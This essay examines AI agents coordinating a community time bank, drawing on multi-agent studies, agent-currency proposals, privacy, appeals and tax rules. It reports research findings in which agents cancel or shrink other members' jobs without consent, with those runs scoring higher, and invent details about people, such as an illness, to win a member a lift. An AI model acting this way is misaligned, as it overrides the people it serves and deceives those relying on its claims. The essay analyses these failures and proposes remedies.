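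As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models interfered instead, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A scheme that judged its agents only by total hours exchanged could therefore miss that some were overriding other members.

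Paliskara and colleagues found that simple rules could prevent many of these failures. They told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day booking, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. With these rules, Opus 5's success rate with separate agents rose from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent. But the single agent apparently didn't get the same rules, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better.

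The food orders needed a different remedy. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often paid without reading it first. When software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without this change.

These results favour a shared coordinator for scarce help, but the researchers built a conflict into every scenario. The average New Zealand time bank has only 36 trades a month, so most requests don't compete with each other. Agents would conflict mainly over the few people in high demand, such as drivers. Separate agents also use more tokens, the chunks of text that models process. In one pass through 74 of the scenarios, Opus 5's messaging teams used 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used by all the versions together.

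Agents with the same information can also all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests to shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of Google's Gemini agents completed 5.0 on average. Giving all nine agents the same number in their instructions raised this only to 5.5, but giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. Using different numbers instead of the same one helped a second model, Sol, by a similar amount, but made no difference to a third, Haiku. A time bank could try giving each agent the list of drivers in a different order, so that they don't all write to Omar first.

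### The case for a personal agent

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using markets help explain why firms exist. These costs include the effort of finding a driver, agreeing on a time and making sure the driver turns up. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to do such work very cheaply, so people could make trades that are now too much trouble to arrange.

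A personal agent can also learn its owner's preferences in more detail. Shahidi and colleagues describe a house-hunter whose agent detects a liking for parks and large windows. With this knowledge, agents could fill in the long rankings that procedures such as deferred acceptance require. Lena's agent might have learned that she gets carsick and would rather wait an hour for Ruth than go with Omar, and Lena wouldn't have to tell the whole scheme. A shared coordinator serving 237 people could easily miss a preference she is too polite to mention.

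ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has a similar vision. The second version of its programme thesis (Obadia, 2026) describes agents as "faithful representatives" that keep their owners' information private, and contrasts them with a single all-knowing AI. An earlier version, *Scaling Trust*, suggests a negotiation in which two agents share private data through secure hardware that erases the data if they can't agree. Lena's and Dev's agents could compare appointments in a similar way and reveal only who should travel on Tuesday.

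That would help if the agents distrusted each other. But the thesis is a plan for funding research, and its tools address only some of the failures in *Worse Together*. The food-order agents had a working channel but didn't read the messages sent through it, so encrypting them would not have helped.

Requests that are easy to send also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who receive huge numbers of job applications because AI has made them easy to write, and they expect some platforms to start charging for posts. In a time bank, Lena's agent could write to every driver within ten miles, and every other agent could do the same. Charging credits for each request would reduce the number of messages, but it would also discourage members who already hesitate to ask. Limiting how many people an agent may contact at once seems better.

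Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* suggests that agents could settle disputes, such as those over a neighbour's leaf blower, that now end in blunt bans. But an essay on the economics website Knowledge Problem warns that when agents reduce some kinds of work, the work of specifying what we want and monitoring the agent matters more. People often discover what they want only after seeing a result. Lena may learn from her first hospital trip that she wants someone to wait with her, which no agent could have arranged from her original request for a lift.

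### A local currency for agents

If agents bargain with ordinary money, richer members can outbid poorer ones. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes giving people equal budgets in a currency made for agents. In its example, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and the other pays it in this currency, which the agent that gave way can spend on something its owner cares about more.

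Suppose Lena and Dev each get 100 priority points a month. Lena's agent could give Dev's agent 30 points if Dev takes Thursday, and Dev could use them later to get a Saturday with Ruth. Omar would still earn ordinary credits for driving. The proposal's standard of fairness comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. When the bidding ends, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover points to their own.

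Equal points are less fair when needs are very unequal. A member who has chemotherapy every week would run out of points long before someone who wants an occasional lift to the shops. American food banks avoid this problem with the shares they use to bid, because head office gives more shares to food banks that serve more poor people. A time bank could do the same, but someone would have to judge who needs more.

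The paper also acknowledges that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, just as Anthropic's stronger model got better prices in the company's office market. People without agents would need some other way to take part.

The researchers are interested in community currencies partly because they have boundaries. Each group could have an agent currency designed for its own aims, and if one failed, the others could keep working. A crash spreads less easily when units are harder to convert into ordinary money. The paper also lists qualities that earlier research recommends for community currencies, including self-government, rapid circulation and little or no exchange for other money.

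This makes sense for agents that share computing power, which they need constantly and can exchange at any hour. It suits a time bank less well, because the agents would still be bargaining over Omar's Tuesday morning. The boundary also protects members less than it seems to. Lena still misses her scan if a fault in the agents' market leaves her without a driver, even though the lost points stay inside the scheme.

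A small scheme could combine the two designs, with personal agents arranging lessons and gardening directly and a shared coordinator allocating drivers and other scarce helpers. Paliskara and colleagues tried something close to this in the computing task by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the lead agent to rank work by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, but the largest teams did not. The combined design still leaves the decisions members care about most to the shared coordinator.

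### Who controls the coordinator

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents are convenient and work well with the platform's systems, but they may steer people towards whatever benefits the platform and make it hard to leave.

MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* notes that a satisfied user cannot tell whether an agent found the best offer or promoted a sponsored one. If the coordinator's supplier also sold home repairs, it might send Lena a paid plumber when a member could have done the job. A council that paid for the coordinator might want it to favour trades that reduce the cost of social care, much as funders in Cambridgeshire pressed their time banks to recruit older people.

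Few time banks could build their own AI, but they can control how a rented one works by keeping the ledger, the members' profiles and the written rules themselves. Members could then vote on who gets priority for lifts, and move the rules to another supplier if they were unhappy.

Keeping this material separately also protects a scheme if the supplier raises its price, changes the model or closes. Glover's first LETS shut down when it lost its bookkeeping this way. A scheme that relied on AI for everything could also lose its directory and its record of the lifts promised for next week. It should save its accounts and these records every week in a form that people can read, and occasionally run for a few days without the AI to find out what is missing.

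Personal agents spread the risk, since a supplier's failure affects only its own customers. This helps less if most members use the same supplier.

### What the AI learns about members

Ordinary requests reveal a lot about the people who make them. Regular lifts to a cancer clinic suggest a diagnosis, and repeated requests for help with benefit forms suggest that someone is short of money. If Ruth asks a neighbour to feed her cat from 3 to 17 August, anyone who reads the request knows when her house will be empty.

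A human coordinator also learns members' private details, but a person's memory can't be copied or searched. A shared AI system would store everyone's details together, so one stolen password could expose them all. Personal agents store each member's details separately, but may reveal some of them during negotiations to strengthen that member's case.

Separate agents may also invent details, such as an illness to get a member a lift. In the shared orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58 percent of runs with separate Opus 5 agents. An AI judged which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgements against people's, so the figure is uncertain.

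Privacy conflicts with fair rationing, because a coordinator with no information about the appointments can't tell that Lena's matters more. It doesn't need her diagnosis, though. It could ask whether an appointment can be rescheduled and how long the wait for another would be, then delete the answers after the trip. Omar needs only the time, the addresses and any practical details, such as whether Lena uses a wheelchair.

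*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests a stronger safeguard, the zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to prove that its owner lives in the area without giving an address. But a trusted body has to certify the underlying fact, and a hospital is unlikely to issue certificates for a time bank, so members would mostly have to take one another's word.

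### How a member can appeal

Suppose Dev can't reschedule his physiotherapy, but the coordinator has misread his answer and refused him Tuesday's lift. He needs someone to correct the mistake before then.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes layered oversight. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, other automated systems can freeze a transaction and collect evidence, and people review only the hardest or most serious cases. This suits markets where agents trade too fast for people to follow. A small time bank can let members go straight to a person, who could review every refused request for a lift.

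Explaining a refusal is awkward because the reason may involve someone else's health. The AI could tell Dev that another member's appointment was harder to move, and give him the phone number of a coordinator who has access to more information. If Dev appeals and is right, the coordinator shouldn't simply take the lift away from Lena, who may have no other way to get there. A small taxi fund would help them both more than a better appeals procedure.

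### How tax and benefit rules treat credits

Most governments tax work that people do in return for something, but not help between neighbours. A time bank falls between the two, because Ruth asks for nothing from Omar himself but still earns a credit.

At the end of 2013, Finland's tax authority issued guidelines for taxing skilled services received through time banks at their market value in euros, according to Resilience's *Helsinki Timebank* (2016). The Helsinki scheme, which had about 3,000 registered members by 2014, objected that the rule destroyed the principle of equal hours and asked for an exemption.

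The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that the tax authority's grey economy unit accepted that ordinary neighbourly help was tax-free but said that work done in exchange was taxable. Suomi.fi's official guide *Organising and participating in neighbourly work* describes such help as unpaid and usually needing no special expertise. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Bottle return, natural berries and handicrafts* explains that all income is taxable unless the law exempts it, so small amounts get no special treatment.

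Teppo Eskelinen, a researcher who has studied time banks, told MTV Uutiset that valuing their hours in euros would effectively destroy them. He thought any tax should also be in hours. Nurseries, parks and other city services could join the time bank and receive credits, which members could earn by working there. Helsinki Timebank already had an internal "timetax", which sent a percentage of the credits each member earned to an organisation the member chose. Eskelinen and van der Wekken suggest that time banks could bring this idea to their work with public authorities. A tax in hours would keep everyone's hour equal in value, but a city couldn't use it to pay nurses' wages.

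Under Sweden's tax rule, the person with the lower wage can owe more tax on an equal swap of hours. If someone does a job on condition of getting one back, both jobs are taxable, and each person declares the value of what they received, according to *Byta tjänster*, a guide from the Swedish tax agency, Skatteverket. Suppose a gardener and a plumber swap an hour of work, worth 150 and 400 kronor respectively at market rates. If both pay 30 percent tax, the gardener owes 120 kronor for the plumbing and the plumber owes 45 for the gardening. People declare the value only if their total income for 2026, including wages, reaches 25,042 kronor, but most people with a regular job earn more than that.

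The US tax authority generally treats barter as income at its market value and requires barter exchanges to report members' trades. Exchanges with fewer than 100 trades a year are exempt from reporting, but a scheme with 36 trades a month would lose the exemption in its third month. Time banks rely instead on Cahn's argument that their credits create only a moral obligation. AI could weaken this argument if personal agents made binding promises or if the software attached a dollar price to each hour.

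British officials counted LETS earnings as income when they calculated benefits. Governments have generally treated time credits more like volunteering, which doesn't reduce benefits. A member who claims sickness benefits may still worry that a record of two hours of digging will look like evidence that they can work.

### What complete records would change

In Hounslow, officials rarely enforced the benefit rules. Enforcement would have taken a lot of work for very little money, and a typical ledger contained little evidence they could use. Many favours never appear in a ledger because the people who did them didn't claim the credits.

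An AI system could record every job, how long it took and the messages in which people agreed to it. Those messages could show whether someone had demanded a return favour, and the job's market value would be easy to estimate from its type. An official could have another AI sort through a year's trades in minutes. A government that had ignored small schemes because they weren't worth the effort of checking might then start to tax them, or to question members' benefits, without changing any law.

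A time bank could also use good records to prove that its members trade as little as members of British LETS did, which would give it a good case for a formal exemption. It would be wise to ask the authorities for a written ruling before introducing an AI that records more than the old ledger did.

The scheme should also set a time limit for keeping conversations and other details that the law doesn't require it to keep, and tell its members what the limit is. It needs to delete these records on a regular schedule from the start, because deleting them after an official has asked for them could be an offence.
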